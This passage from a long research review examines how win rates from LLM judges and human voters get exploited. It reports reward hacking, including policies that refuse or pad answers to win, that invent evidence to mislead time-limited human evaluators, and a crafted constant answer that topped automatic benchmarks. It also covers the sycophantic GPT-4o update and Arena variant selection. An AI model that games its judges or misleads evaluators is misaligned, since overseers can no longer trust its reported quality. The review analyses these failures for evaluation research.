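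The main result depends heavily on suppressing the models' reasoning. Zhou turned off their thinking mode and required a short, structured reply, which deliberately lowered accuracy to leave more wrong answers for training to exploit. Under normal conditions, the gap for the same model on similar problems was 9 points, compared with 74 in the main result.

The judge was not much more reliable in that case, however. After training with reasoning allowed, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers left to accept. A capable model given much harder problems would again be wrong often, and the limit would again be high. (The result with reasoning comes from a single run.)

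For open-ended work, the equivalent of accuracy is the share of answers that are actually better than the baseline's. Nobody can calculate the limit on false gains without knowing that share. There is little room for a false gain when a strong model is tested against a weak baseline, but a great deal in the opposite case, such as the 8-billion-parameter refusing writer tested against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

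### Why a unanimous panel can fail

Requiring unanimity sounds strict. If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers, and their errors are independent, only 12.5% of wrong answers get past all three. Zhou explains the much higher rates in the experiment with a model in which every judge responds to the same thing, how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. If each qᵢ rises with s, and the judges' errors are otherwise independent, then

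panel's false-positive rate = E over s of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ F₁F₂F₃

where Fᵢ is judge i's own false-positive rate. The inequality holds because the answers that one judge is likely to accept are also the ones the other judges are likely to accept.

Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. A panel of three judges who must all accept an answer has a rate of (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% expected if their errors were independent. If training then makes 90% of the wrong answers plausible, the panel accepts 66% of them without any change in the judges.

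If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel in Zhou's experiment would have had a false-positive rate of about 24% before training and 47% after. The observed rates were 44% and 55%. Most of the panel's failure after training therefore came from the judges' individual false-positive rates, which had all risen through training against one of them, rather than from the judges making the same mistakes on the same answers. Llama, the strictest judge, had a false-positive rate of 57% on its own, so adding the other two judges barely helped.

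Other voting rules have the same weakness. Zhou proves that a panel accepts more wrong answers as they become more plausible under any rule, such as majority voting, in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. The proof covers only judges that respond to plausibility. It does not apply to a judge that works out its own answer before looking at the candidate's, which is the remedy Zhou proposes for mathematics.

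Judges also shared errors on programming problems, without any training on verdicts and with reasoning allowed. Three judges from two families unanimously accepted 16% of the incorrect programs written by a small Qwen3 model, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Judges can also share an error because they have the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the training judge and the held-out panel identical rubrics. This isolates mistakes in applying the rubrics, but the panel cannot reveal that the rubrics themselves reward padding.

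### Judges that favour their own or related text

A common source of bias in a held-out judge is some connection with the model it evaluates. The simplest case is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs in which its own answer and another model's had average scores within 0.25 points of each other. It saw each pair in both orders, and a preference for its own answer counted only if it chose that answer both times. The bias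 is

self-preference = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing a designated answer when both come from other models)

The second rate corrects for judges that rarely choose the same answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a comparison rate of 43%, a bias of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time against 42%, a bias of −23 points. Eight of the 20 models were biased towards their own answers, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral, with no clear sign that better models were less biased.

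Seven of the 20 were poor judges in general, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the difference was large. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers and five disfavoured them, which complicates the common assumption, supported by Arena's average figures, that judges overrate themselves. A developer cannot correct for self-preference without measuring it for the particular judge, because even its direction varies.

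The measurement depends on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly identifying which answers are equally good. Their scores for the same answers had a rank correlation of only 0.66, and any preference they share with one of the 20 models would distort that model's result. Yang and colleagues also could not distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a preference for related models' text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which likewise used other models as gold judges, found that self-preference is influenced by the style of the answers and the judge's training data, both of which several models can easily have in common.

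Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text written by an existing one, and the student picks up some of the older model's habits. If the older model or a related one later judges the student, it may favour the student for those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Preference Leakage*, naming it after data leakage, in which test questions end up in the training data.

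In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral-7B, the "student", was trained on each model's answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For two judges, the leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other's student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

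The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Results were similar when the student was Qwen-2.5-14B. A score near zero does not show that either judge is fair, because the measure detects only differences between the two judges and would miss a bias they share.

The effect weakened as the connection between the judge and the source of the training text became more distant:

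| Who wrote the student's training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series in the same family | 2.8% |

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers did have distinctive features. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for about half of the effect.

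Training on a judge's verdicts caused much less leakage than training on its text. When the students were trained with DPO on pairs the judges had labelled, the score was 5.2%. However, this was after a modest amount of training, and strong selection on verdicts can have a much larger effect, as the refusing writer showed.

These results make the origin of a held-out judge important to any evaluation. A judge from another model family avoids the strongest forms of leakage if none of the policy's training text came from that family. Developers seldom disclose the sources of their training text, so outsiders usually cannot check this.

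### Exploits that a second judge catches

Exploits that fool one judge do not always fool another. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges during training and gave them to Llama-3.2-3B, a judge from another family. On the earlier scale of lost resistance, from 0 for none to 1 for all, answers that had fooled the weakest training judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies, so those exploits hardly transferred. For answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges, the figures ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, although some of the answers behind the 7B figures were correct and the answer-checking program had misread them.

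Zhou's results look less alarming on this scale, at least for Llama, whose false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57%. That is a loss of 0.17, within Wang's range. Gemma lost 0.65, almost as much as the training judge's 0.73. The two studies are therefore compatible, and transfer seems to depend a good deal on which held-out judge a developer chooses.

In both Wang's experiment and Liu and colleagues', exploits of better training judges were more likely to work on another judge too. This may be because a weak judge has flaws that other judges lack, while the errors a good judge misses are ones most judges would accept. If so, improving the training judge makes exploitation slower but also harder for a held-out judge to detect. The evidence for this is still thin. Wang read samples of the wrong answers and found similar kinds of mistakes whichever judge had accepted them, and Liu and colleagues'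 results may be due more to imitation than to the judges' quality.

Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs the policy exploited the judge, raising approval by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, approval did not rise. A Qwen3-4B judge left out of training checked three of the five runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in two exploited runs and fell slightly to 31% in a clean one. Because the held-out judge followed the training judge in all three, a developer who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted the two exploited runs as improvements.

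Length was a better clue to exploitation in those runs. The share of answers that exceeded the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40% in the exploited runs and stayed at 12% and 23% in the clean ones. Checking for longer answers would not catch every case, since the exploited answers in Zhou's Qwen3 experiment became shorter.

A few judges are very hard to fool. Lyu and colleagues tested xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to compare answers with a reference. None of their 14 kinds of non-answer fooled it on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in training. Judges also differed widely in which non-answers they accepted. One judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, while the model it was built from did so on 13%. Used as a held-out judge, xVerify would have exposed any of these exploits immediately. However, it relies on a reference answer, and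 none exists for a letter or a piece of advice.

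## Whether human voters are harder to exploit

Human votes are the last resort for judging a letter or a piece of advice. Developers already check LLM judges by how often they agree with human votes, which makes sense, since a letter is good largely because its readers find it good. If the answers that training produces don't exploit human voters too, developers can go back to human votes when an automatic judge becomes unreliable.

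But voters make mistakes too. They may miss a false statement or approve of flattery they would object to a week later. A test of whether training exploits people therefore needs a gold measure other than their quick verdict, such as an answer key or their own opinion after more thought.

### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled study of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks with known answers. In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, typically around 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

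People are too slow to supply rewards during training, so Wen and colleagues used automatic judges instead. For question answering, they trained one policy on a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

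People then judged answers the policies gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. For question answering, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training judge | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
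|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judge trained on verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, judge trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions cannot explain the rise.

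The human evaluators were in effect a held-out judge, since no policy trained on their verdicts. They lost 0.41, 0.44 and 0.26 on the earlier scale of lost resistance, compared with 0.17 (Llama) and 0.65 (Gemma) for the held-out judges in Zhou's experiment with school mathematics. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the humans did not resist exploitation noticeably better than an LLM judge from another model family.

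Training had made the policies' errors harder to detect. In question answering, the trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original policy's incorrect programs typically failed the first. The trained policies' programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort does not explain the missed errors.

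More evaluators would not have solved the problem. Suppose that all wrong answers are equally convincing and that evaluators decide independently. A majority of 101 evaluators will accept a wrong answer about 3% of the time if each accepts it with probability 41%, but 99.9% of the time if each accepts it with probability 65.1%. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so the majority's error rate would rise less sharply, but adding evaluators helps only with answers that most of them judge correctly.

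Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to a sample of 160 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with imperfect judges. For question answering, evaluators were more often unsure, because this training rewarded only the choice of answer and not the argument for it. The policies trained with imperfect judges had therefore learned to mislead people mainly because of those judges' flaws, and people were much better at catching errors from a policy trained without them.

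### The missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later examined the study's code and found a problem that weakens the study considerably: the training program had cut the passages very short. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that in 86% to 88% of cases too little was left to determine the correct answer. The reward models did not see the passages at all. The policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not tell whether it had, so training could reward little except sounding right.

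Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three cases, question answering with a general reward model. They restored the missing text to the passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no exploitation. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in the original setup, so the missing text was not the only cause of that decline.

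Wen and colleagues defended their setup in a reply printed in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that a judge without the passage resembles a person with no time to check a long article. That comparison fits some human voters, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention either limitation.

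Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so its measurements of human error still stand. The evaluators could see the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after the policy was trained. It is now unclear how often ordinary training would produce such a policy. The programming result is less affected because the code shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect.

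The corrected experiment also supports the case for human preferences. Training with a reward model based on general preferences led the policy to answer correctly once both models had the text they needed. Learning to persuade helped the policy mainly when it had no honest way to earn approval. This fits Lyu and colleagues' earlier finding that policies exploited their judges only on hard prompts, and suggests that voters are most at risk of being exploited when a model cannot handle a request.

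### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved ChatGPT users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes included using fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations.

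Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between paired answers and usage with those of other users. The users given the new model seemed to like it, and the company's automatic evaluations of behaviour also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

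The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs-based reward because both relied on the immediate reactions of the same kind of people. The test and the reward probably shared nearly all their errors about flattery, so almost all of a false gain would have looked real in the test. OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

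OpenAI also promised changes to its release process. Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even if the A/B test is favourable, and hands-on testing will carry more weight. The company said it was adding evaluations for sycophancy, and that volunteers would test some models in an additional phase before release.

The size of the exploitation is hard to judge because OpenAI published no figures. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the thumbs ratings may be only partly to blame. Users, whose ratings had favoured the update, also helped to expose the problem once the update was in general use. OpenAI monitored their feedback, among other signals, over the two days after the release, and by the end of that time had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable.

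### Picking the best of many variants on Arena

Developers can also exploit voters without training on their votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the result of the best one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had tested ten. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena, as their paper acknowledges.)

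Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and Arena measures each rating with a standard error of 10 points, which takes a little over 1,000 votes. The highest of 27 independent normal draws is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will be rated about 20 points too high. Against an equal opponent, 20 points raises the predicted win rate only from 50% to 52.9%. But in the earlier sample table of 2025 models, 63 points separated first place from tenth, so 20 points would move a model up about three places.

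Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate is reasonable if the variants are equally good, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants should score about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, so voters would have to like some variants more than others.

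The two sides also disagreed about a small experiment. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the difference is noise because the confidence intervals overlap. The difference is within the range of chance, but a developer who is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from such noise.

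Arena's main defence is that fresh votes remove the advantage. This is correct for the part of the advantage that comes from sampling noise. If 1,000 old votes overstate a rating by 20 points and Arena adds 2,000 new ones, the combined rating is about 7 points too high, and a rating from the new votes alone doesn't have this bias.

Real differences in how much voters like the variants will remain after fresh votes. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The top-scoring of 27 variants will then appear about 28 points stronger than the average variant, and half of that lead, about 14 points, will remain however many new votes are collected. Those 14 points may come from better answers or from a style that voters overrate, and more votes from the same people cannot show which.

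### Llama 4 and the disagreement about voters' taste

Llama 4 shows how much a developer can gain by catering to voters. Meta entered a special version of its Maverick model on Arena in April 2025, and it reached second place. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In the more than 2,000 comparisons that Arena published, the special version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It dropped only to fifth when Arena applied style control, its correction for length and formatting.

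In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did attribute the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted in an interview that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

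The 30-place difference is strong evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes. It somewhat exaggerates the difference in ratings, because neighbouring models on the leaderboard are often only a few points apart. It also doesn't prove that voters were mistaken, because no independent measure of quality exists for those conversations and some people may enjoy long answers with emoticons.

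Arena sees no harm in optimizing a model for its voters if the developer is open about it. The Decoder quotes its view that helping models to optimize for the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing". This defence of win rate is hard to refute for matters of taste, but it is much weaker when an answer can be wrong, because the voters are anonymous visitors who may not check anything.

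Singh and colleagues also complained that the large companies receive most of the data. They estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena took the paper to claim that open models account for 8.8% of the comparisons, and objected that the correct figure is 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding these to the models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

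This data is valuable because visitors often ask the same things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. The models' win rates against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

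As Arena pointed out, the judge in this experiment was a language model, GPT-4o, so the result provides little direct evidence about human voters. The model may also have become better at answering typical requests by practising on them, which would not be exploitation and would not show up on a knowledge test. The experiment does show that a large rise in win rate can be specific to one kind of prompt.

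Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy of April 2026, a score based on votes from before a model's release remains preliminary until enough new votes have come in. A developer that wants a score published shortly before the release must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released model differs. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to restrict selection itself by publishing the scores of all private variants and limiting their number, for example to three at a time per developer, but Arena adopted neither reform. Developers may still test as many variants as Arena has room for, and only they see the results of those they do not release.

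Leaderboards with anonymous voters also need safeguards against organised manipulation, in which people work out which model wrote an answer and vote for a favourite regardless of quality.

### Are voters becoming easier to persuade?

Models have become very good at changing people's minds, which raises the question of whether voters can resist them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 points more, and the AI models by about 13 points more.

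The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, the AI models were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could supply. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This may help explain why win rates favor longer answers, since a voter who compares two chatbot answers also faces many claims in little time.

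The experiments don't establish that people's resistance is falling, because they compared different persuaders at about the same time rather than similar voters over several years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, so even voters who are as gullible as before now face much more persuasive text.

The study also did not test the judgments on which a win rate depends. Participants talked with models instructed to persuade them on political questions that have no answer key. They did not have to tell correct answers from incorrect ones or choose between two answers shown together. Side-by-side comparison might protect voters somewhat, because one answer can reveal an error in the other. It is unknown how much it protects them, or whether training on votes makes a model more persuasive in the study's sense.

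### Crude exploits and careful experts

Defenders of human judgment can answer much of this by pointing out that people easily recognise the crude exploits that fool LLM judges. The refusing writer fooled GPT-4.1, but a visitor who asked for a poem would be unlikely to vote for a refusal. A person also wouldn't accept a lone opening brace as the answer to a mathematics problem, though one of Lyu and colleagues' judges often did. Wen and colleagues mention an older example, in which a model trained to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, wrote summaries that people could barely read.

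Wen and colleagues give two reasons why people are harder to exploit than an automatic judge. First, automatic rewards are often simple. Second, the policy trains on them directly, whereas a trick learned from an automatic judge fools people only if it transfers. The second reason is much weaker when a developer adds thumbs ratings to the reward or selects variants by their Arena scores, because people's verdicts then guide the training or selection.

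Even a very small human check can catch crude exploits. If GPT-4.1 prefers a model's answers 90% of the time and people would prefer them only 10% of the time, twenty human comparisons are enough to reveal the discrepancy. A developer who trains against an LLM judge and reports only another LLM judge's win rate has little excuse for omitting a human check.

Subtler errors take time and expertise to find. The answer key for the question-answering dataset combined the judgments of three to five people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, working alone with three minutes per question, disagreed with that key on 41% to 43% of questions even before the policies were trained to earn approval. Guessing would have produced 50% disagreement. This is the clearest available comparison of careful and hurried judges, although it doesn't separate the effect of extra time from that of pooling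 several opinions. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers came closer to the truth than the users in the A/B test, but OpenAI gives no numbers for either group.

But expertise alone is not enough. The programming evaluators knew Python, could run the code and had ten minutes for each program, and they still accepted 48% of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Better tools might help more, but Wen and colleagues had little success with a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

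Careful judgment is also slow. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 verdicts that Arena requires for a new model would take 167 hours of expert work, and a developer would need many times that to supply rewards during training. Experts are therefore more useful for checking a sample of answers than for replacing the crowd.

Experts' verdicts also carry less authority in matters of taste. An expert who finds a bug in a program that voters liked has shown that the voters were wrong, but one who prefers a plainer letter than most readers do may only have different taste. If so, a developer who follows the expert is changing the goal, not correcting an error in the win rate.

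## Whether corrections and stronger judging procedures repair the win rate

Held-out judges and human voters can both miss exploitation, so developers have also tried to correct the judge's verdicts. The simplest methods adjust the win rate afterwards to remove the effect of features such as response length. More ambitious methods use human labels to estimate the judge's error, or change how the judge reaches a verdict so that it is harder to exploit during training.

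### Removing the effect of length and style

AlpacaEval corrects for length with a regression. Dubois and colleagues fit the judge's verdicts on each model with three terms:

P(judge prefers y to y₀) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γₓ)

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in overall strength between the model and the baseline. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The third term allows for prompts on which the baseline does unusually well or badly.

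To get the corrected rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the prompts:

length-controlled win rate = E over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γₓ)

The corrected win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answers if they had been as long as the baseline's. For example, if we leave out the third term, and θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the raw win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%, and the corrected rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

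Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to be detailed:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

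The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's swing from 41 points to 10. The other models' swings hardly changed in points, although they shrank relative to each model's score. Some of the remaining swing may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a version of Llama-3-8B, whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

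The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's answers and about the same length. The regression would attribute the losses to brevity and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

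Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add differences in style to the Bradley–Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

The β values are the models' strengths. z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists, and γ holds the weight of each difference. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Length mattered far more than the other features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

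Style control can also overcorrect. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better, and the regression may count part of that improvement as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

After newer models became noticeably more emotional, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added two features to the list of controls: the number of emojis in each answer and its tone, as classified by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers had been beating neutral ones 64% of the time, and that advantage had counted as part of a model's strength. With these controls, Grok-3 and the special Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

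Correcting for the right bias can help a lot. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested how well a Llama judge could find the best items in a set using only 120 comparisons. Modelling the judge's bias raised the share of the best items it found from 50% to 61%. Choosing the comparisons more efficiently raised it only to 51%, because this only measured the wrong ranking more precisely. Doing both raised it to 82%.

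### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) put these controls to their hardest test with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. A person would reject such an answer at once. The GPT-4 Turbo judge also rejected the first versions, which returned only an argument for a high rating and won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

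The researchers then wrote a text designed to disrupt how the judge read the comparison. They refined it using prompts from a different public dataset, so they did not need the benchmarks' own prompts.

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
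| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction made the result worse. It raised the constant answer's win rate by almost ten points, because the answer was short and the regression adjusts short answers upward.

The regression divides a model's success between the listed features and the model's strength, so the effect of any unlisted feature ends up in the strength. Suppose a certain trick adds δ to the log-odds that the judge prefers an answer. If every one of the model's answers uses the trick and none of the baseline's do, the log-odds become

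(θ_m + δ) − θ_b + (length and prompt terms)

The verdicts on this model determine only the sum θ_m + δ. Adding the trick to the list of features would not help, because every answer from this model uses it. Arena can estimate the effect of emojis because many models use them in only some of their answers. There is no such comparison for an exploit that only one policy has learned, such as the refusing writer's invented usage policies.

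Two other defences also failed. One was to publish only reworded versions of the judge's instructions and keep the real ones secret. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, a text refined on the reworded versions still scored 92.1% under the real instructions. The other was a filter for improbable strings of words, set just loosely enough to pass all the baseline's answers. It also passed a simpler version of the constant answer that had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%.

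People designed these attacks, so they don't show that a model would learn the same trick in ordinary training. Anyone who read two of the null model's answers would also notice that they were identical. But the attack succeeded on benchmarks whose rankings correlated closely with human votes, and one of those benchmarks already corrected for the best-known bias.

### Estimating the judge's error from human labels

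A developer can correct for an error without knowing its cause by having people judge a random sample of the same comparisons. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a method called prediction-powered inference, in which

estimate = (judge's average over all prompts) + (average of human verdict minus judge's verdict on the labelled prompts)

Suppose a judge prefers a model's answers on 90% of 10,000 prompts. People then judge 400 of those prompts, chosen at random. On these 400, the model's win rate is again 90% according to the judge, but 62% according to people. The corrected estimate adds the difference between these two rates to the judge's overall rate, which gives 90% + (62% − 90%) = 62%. The judge's 10,000 verdicts alone would have given a 95% confidence interval of 89.4% to 90.6%, centered 28 points above the corrected estimate.

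The corrected estimate is unbiased no matter what fooled the judge, so it would work for the null model and the refusing writer as long as people judged their answers correctly.

Its precision, however, comes almost entirely from the human labels. With N judge verdicts and n labels,

variance = Var(judge's verdict) / N + Var(human verdict − judge's verdict) / n

The first term is tiny here, but the second is not. Using only the 400 human labels, the standard error would be 2.4 points. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 2.9 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A refined version of the method avoids this loss of precision by giving less weight to a judge whose verdicts correlate weakly with people's. Even in the best case, in which the judge approves every answer that people prefer, the combined estimate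 would be only about as precise as one based on 480 human labels alone.

With the best weighting and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by

1 / (1 − r²)

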